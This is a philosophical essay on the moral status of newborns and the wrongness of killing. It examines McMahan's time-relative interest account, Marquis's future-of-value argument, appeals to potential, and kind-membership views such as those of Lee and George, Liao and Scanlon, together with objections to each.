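For a one-year-old, the study may matter more. McMahan counts continuity in the organisation of the brain among the ties between an infant and its later self, so a memory trace that lasted into adulthood might count even if the person could never recall it. But the study tested memory only within a single session. Even a lasting trace would be a weak tie if it never affected what the person thought or wanted.

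### A different rule for killing persons

If the wrongness of killing depended only on the victim's stake in living, killing the 90-year-old in the table would be a fifteenth as wrong as killing the 20-year-old, and less wrong than killing the chimpanzee. McMahan tests this idea by imagining a student, Raskolnikov, who painlessly kills people to give their money to Oxfam. Some victims are young, clever or cheerful and others are old, dull or gloomy, so they lose very different amounts of good, but most people think the killings are all equally wrong.

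McMahan accepts this and concludes that harm is not the main reason why killing a person is wrong. He holds that self-aware, rational beings have a worth that we must respect, and that killing one against their will violates it, however little life they have left. A person's remaining years matter only when we must choose whom to save, or in rare cases where killing someone is permissible. For example, if a bystander can stop a runaway trolley from killing hundreds of people only by diverting it towards either a 20-year-old or a 90-year-old, he should divert it towards the 90-year-old.

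A different rule applies to beings that lack these abilities. Killing them is wrong mainly because of what they lose, and other people's interests can outweigh their loss. McMahan applies this rule to animals, conscious fetuses and newborns.

McMahan still thinks that killing a newborn is usually wrong, partly because its parents are forming a bond with it. But he allows that the parents' interests could outweigh the baby's if it had a serious defect, nobody would adopt it, and caring for it would keep them from having a healthy child. Singer would say that the healthy child's happiness makes up for the baby's death, but McMahan relies mainly on what the parents stand to lose.

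The rule for persons raises a question about older children. Self-awareness and reason develop gradually, but McMahan's account gives all persons the same protection, however much of these abilities they have. A child just short of the required level could therefore be sacrificed for others, while a slightly more developed child could not. McMahan raises a similar puzzle about adults. If killing us is worse than killing animals because of our higher mental abilities, it is not obvious why killing a brilliant person is no worse than killing a dull one.

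### Toddlers and the limits of the discount

In the table, the two-year-old's stake is little more than half the 20-year-old's. Few parents would accept that a two-year-old loses so much less by dying than a 20-year-old. A defender of the discount could raise the two-year-old's ties to 0.7, which would make the two stakes about equal. But if we choose the figures to fit our existing beliefs, we cannot use the theory to test those beliefs.

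McMahan considers a related charge of circularity. He uses our beliefs about the deaths of fetuses and infants as evidence that psychological ties matter, and then uses their importance to justify those beliefs. He replies that two claims can support each other if each is plausible on its own. The reply is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a newborn's death is a lesser misfortune.

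Williams's mad scientist is a harder case. Suppose the scientist is about to erase all of a young man's memories, beliefs and desires. If the man died just before this happened, his death would still be a serious misfortune for him, although he had almost no psychological links to the future he lost. A newborn has more years ahead, so its death should apparently be worse.

McMahan answers that the man would keep his adult abilities and an intact brain, but a baby's brain has to change enormously. He thinks growth breaks continuity, much as decay does. He compares the baby's growth to a gene therapy that would raise someone's mind almost to the level of a god's, and says that person might reasonably see the therapy as a threat.

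This is hard to accept. A baby's brain develops through its own ordinary growth, and we don't think that a girl who learns to talk is losing her connection to her future. The Cure is also a doubtful guide to infancy. It is frightening because it would destroy memories and values you already have, but a newborn has hardly any to lose. Our reluctance to take it may show that we don't want to lose what we are, rather than that a future matters little to a being that has only begun to develop.

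### Injuries that show up later

If a baby's future counts for little when someone kills it, perhaps it should also count for little when someone injures it. McMahan imagines a hospital patient who smokes a drug, knowing that the fumes will sterilize the unconscious young adult in the next bed. He compares her with a pregnant woman who sterilizes her fetus. Both victims will be adults who cannot have children, and it is hard to see why the injury to the fetus should matter less because it happened earlier.

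McMahan replies that the injured fetus will grow into an adult with a strong interest in being able to have children, but a fetus that dies will have no later interests to frustrate. Others could give the same reply about the capsule that will cause a child agony in ten years.

He also explains why outsiders may not apply the discount in these cases. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease may reasonably care less about pain she will feel when her mind is almost gone. Her doctors must care about that pain as much as her pain today, because their reason to relieve it does not depend on her ties to her future.

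But this reply implies that some injuries are worse than death. If an injury to a newborn made each of its 60 adult years a quarter less good, the adult would lose 15 on the scale in the table, whereas a newborn who was killed would lose 8. Someone who had injured a baby like this could therefore reduce the harm by painlessly killing it. Almost nobody accepts this about newborns, though many people accept something similar about early pregnancy. They think that a woman who damages a fetus and then gives birth may do something worse than a woman who has an abortion.

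### The orphaned newborn

McMahan's uneasy conclusion about orphaned newborns comes from a case in which a woman who wants to raise a child alone becomes pregnant by artificial insemination and dies giving birth. She has no family or close friends. Three five-year-olds in the same hospital will soon die unless they get organ transplants, and her baby is healthy and has the right tissue type. On McMahan's view, it seems permissible to kill the baby for its organs, and perhaps even required.

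McMahan looks for ways to avoid this conclusion. A couple who hoped to adopt the baby would be disappointed, but they could usually adopt another child. Doctors could wait for one of the three children to die and use that child's organs to save the other two. But McMahan thinks that would be worse, because the five-year-old has a greater stake in living than the baby and has parents who would grieve. So he accepts the conclusion.

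On McMahan's view, killing the baby is permissible because the baby is not owed the respect that forbids surgeons to kill one adult to save three others. Killing the baby to save three children would do less harm with or without the discount. In the invented figures, the baby's stake is 8 and the children's stakes total 135 with the discount, while without it the baby would lose 80 years and the children 225. The discount would make the difference only if there were one sick child, since the baby's stake would be 8 against the child's 45 with the discount and 80 against 75 without it.

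McMahan argues that almost everyone faces this problem, since most people would let surgeons kill a healthy baboon, like the chimpanzee, to save a child. To protect the orphan, they need a difference other than mental ability that justifies the unequal protection. McMahan thinks the only candidates are the baby's potential and its membership of the human species, and he rejects both. Anyone who disagrees with him about the orphan has to defend one of these, find another difference, or oppose killing the baboon for its organs.

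## The loss of a valuable future, and potential

If surgeons took the orphaned newborn's organs, the baby would lose about eighty years of life. McMahan discounts that loss because the baby's psychological ties to those years are weak. Others think the loss counts in full, and that losses like it are the main reason killing anyone is wrong. The American philosopher Don Marquis gave the best-known defence of this view in *Why Abortion is Immoral* (1989). He thought most philosophers at secular universities attributed opposition to abortion to religious dogma or confused argument, and he set out to argue against abortion without relying on either. He was writing about fetuses, but his argument applies even more easily to newborns.

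### Marquis's argument

Marquis starts from something nobody disputes, that it would be wrong to kill you or me, and asks why. The reason can't be that killing brutalises the killer, since a brutalised killer is someone who has got used to doing something terrible, and we still need to know why it is terrible. Nor can it mainly be the grief of friends, because it is wrong to kill a hermit. Marquis thinks that killing is wrong because of what it does to the victim, who loses all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of her life. She values some of these already and would have come to value others. He calls what she loses a "future like ours". Applied to newborns, the argument runs:

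1. It is seriously wrong to kill an ordinary adult.
2. What mainly makes it wrong is that the adult loses a valuable future.
3. So there is an equally strong presumption against killing anyone else who would lose such a future.
4. A healthy newborn would lose such a future.
5. So there is as strong a presumption against killing a healthy newborn as against killing an adult.

None of these steps relies on a soul. A newborn can lose a valuable future without knowing it has one, just as a baby with an ear infection can benefit from antibiotics without knowing about them. The argument doesn't depend on the baby's species either. Marquis says it would be just as wrong to kill intelligent beings from another planet if they had futures like ours, and he leaves open whether some mammals do.

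The argument depends mostly on its second step. Marquis supports it by noting that people dying of cancer think of their death as a misfortune because of the years they will miss. *An Argument That Abortion Is Wrong*, a later restatement, adds that dying today seems no worse than falling into a coma today and dying in thirty years without waking, even though the coma would prolong your biological life. So the loss of conscious life is what matters.

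The main rival to the second step is Tooley's idea that killing is wrong because it frustrates a desire to live. Marquis objects that it is wrong to kill a suicidal teenager who has no such desire. He also thinks Tooley has the explanation backwards, since we want to live because of the good things in life. If the harm of death depended on that desire, we could make an early death harmless by changing people's desires, which Marquis finds absurd.

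Marquis thinks one merit of his account is that it protects infants directly. Philosophers who base the right to life on self-awareness must separately explain why we should protect babies, and he thinks these explanations fail. For example, Feinberg's point about encouraging kindness shows at most that we should be kind to the infants we intend to keep.

The argument also gives a reason to rank a newborn above a dog, because the baby would lose a longer life with more in it. Sentience alone could not give that reason. But Marquis doesn't say which features of our futures make them so valuable, and Donald Wilson, in *Abortion, Persons, and Futures of Value*, argues that the account relies on a hidden theory of moral status. He has a point, because a dog also loses everything it would have enjoyed. If killing it is much less serious, we need to know whether it loses less or its losses count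 for less.

### Whose future it is

A baby can lose a future only if that future would have been the baby's own. As *Schrödinger's fetus examined* points out, Marquis's argument requires the same individual to persist from the beginning to adulthood. Animalism, the view that we are living human organisms, meets this requirement, since the organism in the cot is the one that will later go to school and fall in love. McMahan's view that we are minds also meets it for a full-term newborn.

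The objection works only if no adult was ever a newborn, a view Tooley came to hold. Søren Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, finds it odd to suppose that two or three different beings live each human life, one after another.

The theories disagree about babies born before their brains can support consciousness. According to *The Identity Objection to the future-like-ours argument*, if our identity depends on psychology, then a fetus that cannot yet feel anything does not have a future in the sense that we do. The same would be true of a baby in an incubator at that stage.

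Animalism seems to protect this baby, but the philosopher Skott Brill argues that it does not. He relies on McMahan's account, on which an organism has experiences only because a part of it does, and concludes that the organism does not itself lose a future like ours. *Does the Identity Objection to the future-like-ours argument succeed?* replies that, even on McMahan's account, there is a strong case that the organism has the experiences directly. This dispute matters little for a full-term baby, which already has a mind that will enjoy the later years.

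Someone could accept that a baby is the same individual as the later adult and still doubt that the baby already has an interest in living the adult's life. *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential* replies that the future belongs to the child and not to "some random other", so reaching it is already in her interest. This reply supports the claim that a newborn has some interest in living, but to show that the interest is as strong as an adult's, Marquis would also have to reject McMahan's discount.

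### Whether sperm and eggs lose a future

If it is wrong to prevent a valuable future, contraception looks wrong too. Marquis answers that contraception deprives nobody of a future. It would be arbitrary to say that the sperm loses the future rather than the egg, or vice versa. If each lost one, there would be two losses, although only one child would have been born. The pair cannot lose it either, because no actual pair exists before conception, only millions of possible ones.

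Norcross (1990), in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception*, argues that it doesn't matter if we cannot say who suffers the loss. He imagines two prisoners in separate cells that will fill with poison gas at noon. One second before noon, a computer will close the vent in one cell, chosen at random. An official who wants both men dead unplugs the computer. Nothing settles which prisoner would have lived, yet the official has done something as bad as killing one man.

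Norcross also answers the point about counting. Suppose two people will die unless they physically merge into one person, and an enemy locks the door between them. Both lose the same future, and the enemy has acted at least as badly as someone who kills one person.

These cases answer Marquis's points about arbitrariness and counting, but all their victims are people. We already think that the official wrongs the prisoners, whereas it is hard to believe that anyone can wrong an egg. Norcross expects this reply and says that the difference between a new organism and the cells that were about to form it is no more important than the difference between a being that can feel and one that cannot.

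That is a serious challenge to Marquis's view of early abortion, but a defender of newborns can agree with Norcross and say that it is seriously wrong to deprive a sentient being of a valuable future. This version covers a newborn and leaves out sperm, eggs and embryos. Marquis would reject it because he thinks sentience is not necessary. He points out that a man who is unconscious for a month can still be the victim of a killing. The defender can answer that the man's brain still has the capacity to feel.

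### Greater and smaller losses

On Marquis's account, a newborn loses more by dying than a 20-year-old does, and an embryo loses most of all. McMahan finds this unbelievable, since just before conception there would have been nobody to lose anything. He adds that about two-thirds of conceptions end in death before birth, yet even scientifically advanced countries spend very little of their medical research money on preventing these deaths.

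Marquis accepts part of the conclusion, since he says a fetus loses at least as much as an adult. The spending is weak evidence against him, because many early embryos have defects that no treatment could repair. The conclusion is also less surprising for newborns than for embryos, since many people already believe that killing a baby is as bad as killing an adult.

The account has a similar problem with adults, because it seems to make killing a 20-year-old worse than killing a 40-year-old. *The Scourges* quotes McMahan's complaint that this "profoundly offends our sense of the moral equality of persons".

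Marquis can reply that he never said the wrongness of killing depends on the size of the loss. He claims only that having a valuable future is enough to create a strong presumption against killing, and both victims have one. But he also argues that his account explains why killing is among the worst crimes, since it takes more from the victim than robbery or assault does. If a larger loss makes murder worse than robbery, it is not obvious why a larger loss would not also make one murder worse than another.

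His later article suggests a better answer, that killing takes away all of the victim's future while other crimes take only part of it. A young man and an old man both lose everything they have left. But a mouse does too, so we would still have to explain why losing everything is so much worse for some beings than for others.

The loss of a future also cannot explain why surgeons may not kill one person for organs that would save three, because three people together usually lose more by dying than one does. Marquis says he is not offering a complete ethics of killing, so he can add a rule against sacrificing one person for others. He would then have to show that the rule covers newborns. It plausibly does if they have as much to lose as we do, but McMahan would say the rule protects persons because of their self-awareness and reason.

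### Babies with short or limited futures

Some babies will live only for weeks, and others will never think much beyond an infant's level. The bioethicist Carson Strong used similar cases, of people who are terminally ill or have severe cognitive impairments, as counterexamples to Marquis. It is wrong to kill these people, although their futures are not much like ours. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that a future can be valuable without being like ours. In *Strong's objections to the future of value account*, Marquis admits that "a valuable future" and "a future like ours" are both fuzzy, and suggests clarifying them so that they mean the same thing.

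In *Broadening the future of value account of the wrongness of killing*, Di Nucci objects that Marquis's narrow reading violates basic principles of equality and permits some of the killings Marquis wants to condemn. On a broad reading, a baby who will never talk but will enjoy music and company for thirty years has a valuable future. But a dog will also enjoy its future, so the broad reading makes it harder to separate babies from dogs. In the later *Analysing the Wrongness of Killing*, Di Nucci found versions of Marquis's account better than many of the alternatives but concluded that none of the views he examined was satisfactory.

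Marquis's second defence is that a valuable future is sufficient but not necessary to make killing wrong, so it may be wrong for other reasons to kill nursing-home patients who have no such future. Killing a dying baby could also be wrong for other reasons, but his account leaves those reasons unspecified.

Marquis's account implies that death takes nothing valuable from a baby who can expect nothing but pain. He welcomed this implication for adults who want to die. Tollefsen (2025) observes that Marquis reached nearly the same conclusion about abortion as defenders of the sanctity of life, but thought his theory better than theirs because it did not rule out euthanasia. He could therefore accept the mercy killings at Groningen in the worst cases while condemning the killing of a healthy newborn.

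### What potential is

Marquis says that his argument does not rely on babies being potential persons. Potential is a power the baby has now, whereas a future is what it stands to lose, and a being can have one without the other. A newborn with a healthy brain and an untreatable heart defect has the potential to reason but may die tonight. A kitten that will be given a drug tomorrow to make it rational has a rational future but does not yet have the power to develop reason.

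A valuable future and potential are harder to separate when critics ask what kind of future a newborn has. Peter McInerney, another early critic of Marquis, argued that a fetus has only the potential to develop a personal future, and someone could say the same of a newborn. Mark Brown proposed that the future that matters is one its owner can represent to herself, which a newborn cannot do. Marquis titled his reply *A defence of the potential future of value theory*, which suggests that he came to see potential as part of his own view.

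Holm explains potential by comparing it with fragility. A champagne flute is fragile because of how it is made, even if it never leaves its packaging. A sturdy vase isn't fragile, even though enough force would break it. Similarly, a being has the potential to reason only if its own properties would bring reasoning about, which makes the potential intrinsic. The potential is also active, because the being develops through its own powers, whereas a flute breaks only when something hits it.

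A healthy newborn clearly has this kind of potential. People who argue from potential add that it already gives the newborn the moral status of an adult. Under what Tooley calls the potentiality principle, if some property gives an adult a right to life, then any organism that will come to have that property in the normal course of its development has a right to life now.

Coady objected, in the case of embryos, that a potential champion is not yet a champion. Someone might reply that an acorn has some value because of the oak it could become, and a baby surely has more. Tooley thinks this reply confuses value with rights. Even if the world would be better with fewer people, that would not make it right to kill anyone, so a right to life does not depend on how valuable a life is.

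### The kitten and the chimpanzees

Tooley also tried to refute the potentiality principle with an example:

1. If an injection could make a kitten grow into a cat that thinks and talks, the adult cat would have a right to life.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to kill an ordinary kitten instead of giving it the injection.
3. Stopping a process is no worse than deliberately not starting it, if the motives are the same, starting it takes little effort and nothing else is at stake.
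4. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had already received the injection.
5. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human baby.
6. So if it is seriously wrong to kill a baby, the baby's potential is not the reason.

The third step is the most controversial, since most people think it worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Tooley believes they are misled by differences in motive and effort. Suppose Jones wants Smith dead. He might shoot Smith, or he might see that a bomb is about to kill Smith and gladly say nothing. Tooley thinks Jones acts equally badly in both cases.

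One answer to Tooley is that a baby's potential is natural, while the kitten's comes from outside. This is a good reason to treat an ordinary kitten differently from a baby, because an ordinary kitten has no power to become rational. It is less convincing once the kitten has had the injection. Tooley says it makes no moral difference when a being acquired its potential, and he seems right. If an injection cured a fatal flaw in a week-old baby's brain development, nobody would think the baby's potential counted for less because it came from an injection.

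A defender of potential could better reply that the injected kitten now matters as much as the baby. Tooley's third step applies only if nothing else is at stake, but she thinks something else is, because the injected kitten can already be wronged. She can accept that Jones acted equally badly in both stories, since Smith had a right to life in both. Tooley says that his opponents must either reject the third step or protect every kitten in a world with such a drug, but she need protect only the kittens that have had it. Protecting them may sound strange, but many people would hesitate to drown a kitten that was going to start talking in a year or two.

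McMahan tested his students' intuitions about potential by telling them an invented story in which some chimpanzees, trained for most of every day from birth to age ten, had developed the mental abilities of a four-year-old child. Some chimpanzees had apparently had this potential all along, so he asked whether we had been making a tragic mistake by treating them as mere animals. Students who believed the story tended to say no. They thought a chimpanzee would have a child's moral status only if it actually developed the abilities. McMahan concluded that most of his students did not really regard potential alone as a source of high moral status.

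The story tests a weaker kind of potential than the one McMahan describes elsewhere in the same article. There, he takes the claim to be that babies will become rational persons with only the outside support they need to stay alive and healthy. The chimpanzees lack this potential because they need ten years of intensive teaching, so students could consistently grant a child's status to babies but not to the chimpanzees.

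But this defence raises a problem, because babies need more than food and warmth. A child nobody speaks to will not learn a language. To separate babies from the chimpanzees, we have to say that being spoken to is part of a child's normal upbringing and that ten years in a laboratory is not part of a chimpanzee's. We can reasonably ask why what is normal for a species should matter so much morally.

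Recent work on embryo models, clusters of stem cells that imitate an early embryo, has made scientists and ethicists look more closely at the idea of potential. In *Beyond integration*, Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of understanding potential, which have different moral implications. Potential can mean possibility (what could happen in some circumstances), probability (how likely it is to happen) or predisposition (a built-in tendency to develop in a certain way).

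McMahan's chimpanzees have only the possibility of thinking like a four-year-old, whereas a baby with an untreatable heart defect has the predisposition to reason but almost no chance of doing so. Defining potential as a predisposition is therefore best for anyone who wants to protect sick babies as well as healthy ones. Holm defines it in a similar way. Neither paper is about newborns, and a predisposition protects someone only if it matters morally.

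Even on this reading, some babies have no potential to reason. McMahan mentions babies born without cerebral hemispheres and those whose genes prevent their brains from developing beyond a chimpanzee's level. If full moral status depends on potential, these babies lack it. Some philosophers credit them with a rational nature that their bodies cannot express, but that appeals to the kind of being they are rather than to their potential.

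### Boonin's appeal to present desires

The American philosopher David Boonin keeps Marquis's idea of a valuable future but thinks it protects only beings that already have desires. In *Defending Abortion Philosophically*, Beckwith describes how Boonin begins his 2002 book *A Defense of Abortion* with two pictures of his son, one showing him as a small boy dancing on a beach and the other a scan taken 24 weeks before he was born. Boonin says both pictures show the same boy, and that it would have been permissible to end his life when the scan was taken.

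Boonin argues that some desires are dispositional, ones we have even when we aren't thinking about them. A woman absorbed in a crossword still wants to live. He also thinks the desires that matter are ideal ones, meaning what a person would want if they understood their situation properly, which is why it is wrong to kill a teenager in despair. As DeGrazia explains, Boonin holds that a being acquires a right to life once it can form actual desires, since these give it an ideal dispositional desire to go on living.

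Boonin's account covers a full-term newborn because it wants warmth and milk. It has no idea of its own future, but it would want to live if it understood that it needed to be alive to enjoy these things. Boonin can therefore protect newborns without requiring, as Tooley does, that they understand what they would lose. But this desire to live is largely hypothetical. A newborn that understood its situation would be very different from any actual newborn, and we could equally say that an embryo would want to live if it could understand anything. Boonin replies that an ideal desire has to correct desires that a being actually has, and an embryo has none. A puppy also has desires, so the baby's higher moral status must still come from the value of its future.

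Boonin holds that the capacity for desire begins with organised activity in the cortex, which he thinks starts between 25 and 32 weeks after conception. His account therefore implies that some of the most premature babies in intensive care have no right to life, whereas Marquis's would protect them as long as they had valuable futures.

Beckwith's main objection involves a man called Bob, who will wake from a coma in nine months with no memories or skills and will have to learn everything again. Boonin accepts that if an accident had wiped a man's brain as blank as that of a fetus before consciousness, his account would not give the man the right to life that we have. He says his critics cannot assume that killing the man would be seriously wrong. Beckwith thinks it plainly would be, and that Bob's past cannot be the reason, since none of it will return. Bob still has a living body that will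 recover and learn, as a fetus's will develop. Most people would probably agree with Beckwith about Bob. If they are right, a being can have a right to life without having any desires yet, and a baby born too early to want anything could have one too.

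## Belonging to a rational kind

Appeals to potential and to a valuable future do little to protect babies who will never be able to reason or who will soon die. In practice, people have sometimes given little weight to the lives of such babies, and of others with much milder disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* mentions the past American practice of letting infants with Down's syndrome die.

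The kind-membership view is meant to protect all of these babies. It holds that every human being has full moral status because it belongs to a kind whose nature is rational, whatever it can do now. On this view, a newborn matters as much as its mother, and nobody matters less for being less intelligent. But defenders disagree about what belonging to such a kind involves, and their answers affect which babies the view covers.

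### A rational nature

Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, give one of the fullest versions. Patrick Lee is a Catholic bioethicist, and Robert George is the Princeton philosopher who called the defence of infanticide "moral madness". By a rational nature they mean a natural capacity to think in concepts and choose freely. An animal can notice that two shapes look alike, but a person can also understand what makes something a triangle. Applied to newborns, their argument runs:

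1. Any being with a rational nature has full moral status.
2. A being with a rational nature has it for as long as it exists, even if it cannot yet reason or no longer can.
3. Every human being has a rational nature.
4. A newborn is a human being.
5. So a newborn has full moral status.

On this account, being human guarantees full moral status but is not the reason for it. Lee and George say we would owe the same respect to rational beings from another planet. The American philosopher Christopher Kaczor, who holds a similar view, distinguishes accounts that base our worth on our endowment (the kind of being we are) from those that base it on our performance.

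Lee (2017) supports the second step in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject* by appealing to the root capacity that Thomists attribute to every human being, which he calls a radical capacity. He compares it to a student's capacity to run a marathon after eight or ten weeks of training. In his view, an adult's working ability is only a more developed stage of this capacity, so a newborn differs from an adult in degree but from the sperm and egg it came from in kind. He thinks it unjust to treat two human beings radically differently because one has developed further.

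But differences of degree can matter greatly. A drizzle and a flood differ in degree, yet it is not arbitrary to evacuate a town only for the flood. Lee needs to explain why development in particular should not matter.

### Equality without ranking

Lee and George's best reason for basing moral status on our nature is that people differ in every ability that philosophers have proposed as its basis. If we matter because we can reason, a genius should have a stronger claim to life than an average person. But a nature does not come in degrees. Some animals are better camouflaged than others, but all are equally mortal, because mortality follows from being an animal. Lee and George say that full moral status likewise follows from having a rational nature, however well or badly someone reasons.

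This view is attractive because it explains why killing a brilliant person is no worse than killing a dull one, a question that puzzled McMahan. But equality might also be explained by a threshold. John Rawls pointed out that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, although some are nearer the centre. Perhaps everyone whose abilities pass a certain level is equal in the same way. That would make adults equal without any claim about their natures, but newborns would fall below the threshold unless we counted abilities they have yet to develop, as Rawls did.

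Lee and George also argue that if people were valuable only for their attributes, they would be mere containers for what matters, and it would be permissible to kill a child if this enabled the parents to have two others with the same attributes. This is a good objection to Singer's view that newborns are replaceable. It is weaker against the view that self-awareness gives a person a claim of her own, because that claim does not pass to a substitute.

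### Genes and the norm for a kind

Matthew Liao, a philosopher at New York University, reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of natures. *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (Liao, 2010) proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that enable it to develop into someone who can act for moral reasons. The genes must be active and working together. On this account, an alien or a machine with some other physical basis for moral agency would also have rights.

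If having the genes for moral agency is enough for moral status, healthy newborns qualify, and so do many babies who have no potential to reason. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) says that anencephaly, in which the cerebral hemispheres never develop, mostly has non-genetic causes such as a lack of folic acid. An anencephalic baby may therefore have all the genes for moral agency. Other babies inherit a defect that lets amino acids build up until they poison the brain, but many of these babies develop normally on a special diet. Liao infers that they also have the genes for moral agency, and that the defect only interferes with how those genes work.

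The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from the idea that we wrong someone when we treat them in a way we could not justify to them. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, he says the beings we can wrong include all those "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes". Judgment-sensitive attitudes are those, such as beliefs and intentions, that a rational being forms and revises in response to reasons. A newborn has few if any of them, and a severely disabled adult may never have many, but both belong to a kind that normally does. So Scanlon thinks we should treat them according to principles they could not reasonably reject, even though they cannot consider any principles.

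### The transgenic spectrum

McMahan imagines a series of animals between a chimpanzee and a human being to test whether species membership matters morally. The series is also awkward for the belief that only human beings have souls. Scientists have already put human genes into pigs, hoping to grow livers that human patients would not reject. McMahan supposes that they could replace more and more of the genes that distinguish chimpanzees from us, which he puts at 6% of the total, with human ones.

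He asks us to compare two individuals from the series. Less than 0.3% of the first one's genes are human, but these include the genes for a human brain. It looks like a chimpanzee and thinks much like a normal adult human. The second has human genes except for 0.3% that come from a chimpanzee, including the genes for the brain. It looks human, with a faintly ape-like face, and has the mind of an unusually dull chimpanzee. If being biologically human were what mattered, the second would have our moral status and the first would have a chimpanzee's, which hardly anyone would accept.

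McMahan considers the view that being human is sufficient but not necessary for full moral status, so that both individuals have it. He finds it coherent but arbitrary. We can explain why self-awareness makes killing worse, because a self-aware being can care about the life it would lose. But biologists assign an animal to a species by its ancestry, its genome or the animals it can breed with, and none of these facts helps explain why it is wrong to kill a human.

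The different versions of the kind-membership view respond to the example in different ways:

| What gives full moral status | Chimpanzee with a human mind | Human being with a chimpanzee's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Being biologically human | no | yes |
| A rational nature (Lee and George) | yes | apparently not |
| The genetic basis for moral agency (Liao) | yes | not on this ground |
| Belonging to a kind that normally responds to reasons (Scanlon) | yes, through its own abilities | yes |

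Lee and George can agree with McMahan about both individuals. Lee says that someone is human because of a nature that includes the power to reason, and that genes are not central. On his view, a creature without that power is not really a human being, whatever it looks like. So the example refutes the view that species membership alone is the basis of moral status, but it does not refute Lee and George.

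Gradual genetic change threatens Lee and George's argument about equality. Suppose scientists change the genes for the brain one at a time, producing a series of creatures. If a rational nature has no degrees, somewhere in the series there must be a creature with full moral status next to an almost identical one without it. Lee and George could reply that this point exists even if we cannot find it, since a being either can or cannot grasp a concept. But if the power to reason depends entirely on how a brain grows, it is more likely to fade gradually along the series than to stop at one gene.

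### Why the norm should settle one member's status

McMahan uses a different example against views that appeal to what is normal for a kind. His Superchimp is a chimpanzee that gene therapy has given the mind of a ten-year-old. The Catholic legal philosopher John Finnis has written that to be a person is to belong to a kind characterized by a rational nature. Chimpanzees are not such a kind, so on his view the Superchimp would not be a person, which seems absurd. Scanlon's view avoids this result because the Superchimp can respond to reasons himself.

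McMahan then supposes that Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. It would now be normal for a chimpanzee to be able to respond to reasons, so on Scanlon's principle every ordinary chimpanzee would gain a new moral status, although nothing about it had changed. This is a strong objection, because if an animal's status can rise when other animals become cleverer, the status does not rest on anything about that animal.

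One reply is that the norm for a kind affects how we judge its members, as with Beckwith's puppy that never barked. If a child's good depends on what is normal for human beings, perhaps the way others should treat the child does too. The claim about the child's good is plausible, and it gives us a reason to help a disabled child learn to talk but no such reason to teach a rabbit. But it doesn't follow that someone who falls short of a norm has the status of those who meet it. For example, an unlucky law student who fails every exam cannot practise law, even though she has missed something that a rabbit has not.

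Lee also rejects the argument that disabled human beings have rights because typical members of their kind can reason. He says the individual itself must have whatever property gives it rights.

Scanlon's second reason for including people with severe disabilities is that they are born to us, or to others to whom we owe justification. He says this "tie of birth" gives us good reason to treat them as human. This reason would not extend to chimpanzees, however many Superchimps there were. McMahan points out that it is quite different from the idea of belonging to a rational kind. Intelligent Martians have no tie of birth to human babies, so this reason would not apply to them. The tie belongs with accounts that base an infant's protection on its relationships.

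### Babies who seem to lack the capacity

If each baby must itself have a rational nature, defenders have to show that every baby does. McMahan and Marquis have objected that anencephalic babies do not. Lee answers, as other Thomists do, that these babies have the capacity but something is blocking it. From conception they had the materials and genetic programme for building a brain, and surgeons may one day learn to correct the fault.

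This is reasonable for a baby whose development went wrong because of a missing vitamin, but it works less well for a baby whose genes never contained a workable programme. Rainbolt (2016), reviewing Liao's book about children's rights, *The Right to Be Loved*, imagines two week-old infants, neither of whom has any mental states or any reasonable prospect of moral agency. Infant A has normal genes, but something went wrong in the middle of the pregnancy. Infant B has a severe genetic defect that dates from before conception. Liao's account gives rights to A and leaves open whether B has rights on some other ground. Some people will think that two babies with the same mental lives must have the same rights for the same reason.

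Lee's view has a similar problem. If B never had a radical capacity to reason, B is not a human being by Lee's definition, even though B has human parents. Lee could say that B's genes still contain a damaged version of the programme, but then it is hard to say what would count as lacking the programme.

Christopher Grau's *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account* (2010) illustrates the same difficulty with an imagined case. Radiation has left your daughter Betsy conscious but unable ever to become a moral agent. Doctors assure you that the radiation did not damage the genes for moral agency, so you are relieved to learn that she has rights. Then they call to say that they mixed up the test results. Betsy is missing one of those genes and may have no rights after all. Surely her rights could not depend on that test result.

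Liao replies that his account gives only one sufficient condition for having rights, so Betsy may have them for other reasons. He adds that anyone who relies on species membership faces a parallel case, in which a test shows that the child lacks a gene essential to being human. This seems right if "human" is a biological term. But Grau means the everyday idea of a human being, and most parents would call a child born to them human whatever a test showed.

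Grau also asks why the genes should matter. They seem valuable because they normally produce moral agency, and in Betsy's case or an anencephalic baby's they never will. Liao answers that something can be extremely important even if it is valuable only as a means to something else, as water is. But water matters because people can drink it, and genes that can never produce moral agency are like water that nobody can reach. The objection has much less force for a healthy newborn, whose genes are already building the brain she will reason with.

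### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer defines speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. He compares it to racism, because both favour a biological group without good reason. Catholic Moral Theology's *Why Christians Should Reject Speciesism* reports that Marquis accused Kaczor of speciesism. The post approves of much in Kaczor's book but agrees that Marquis was right to make the charge.

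The charge is not quite fair to Lee and George or to Liao, who would give full moral status to any animal, alien or machine that had the relevant property. They could be wrong about whether the property matters, but they do not favour human beings because they are human.

Grau accepts the label of speciesism. He thinks that simply being human matters morally, and that this fits the conviction that all human beings have a basic moral status better than Liao's genetic account does. He does not claim that only being human matters, so an alien or an ape could have the same status for another reason. Liao objects that belonging to a species is more like belonging to a race than like the bond between parent and child, and that Grau gives no reason to think it valuable.

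Grau made a fuller case in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), which defends an essay by Bernard Williams called "The Human Prejudice". Williams thought people can give "he's a human being" as a reason for helping someone without backing it up with a further reason. Racists, by contrast, seldom say only "he's white", and usually invent some false claim about intelligence or character. Williams also imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the universe would be better without us. He thought it would be appropriate to ask a human being who agreed with them, "Whose side are you on?"

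Williams was right that reasons have to stop somewhere, and someone who bases moral status on sentience cannot prove that pain matters either. But some people have treated race as a reason that needs no support, and they were wrong. Williams's example of the aliens tests our loyalty to one another, and that loyalty does not show that a baby would have any claim on the aliens.

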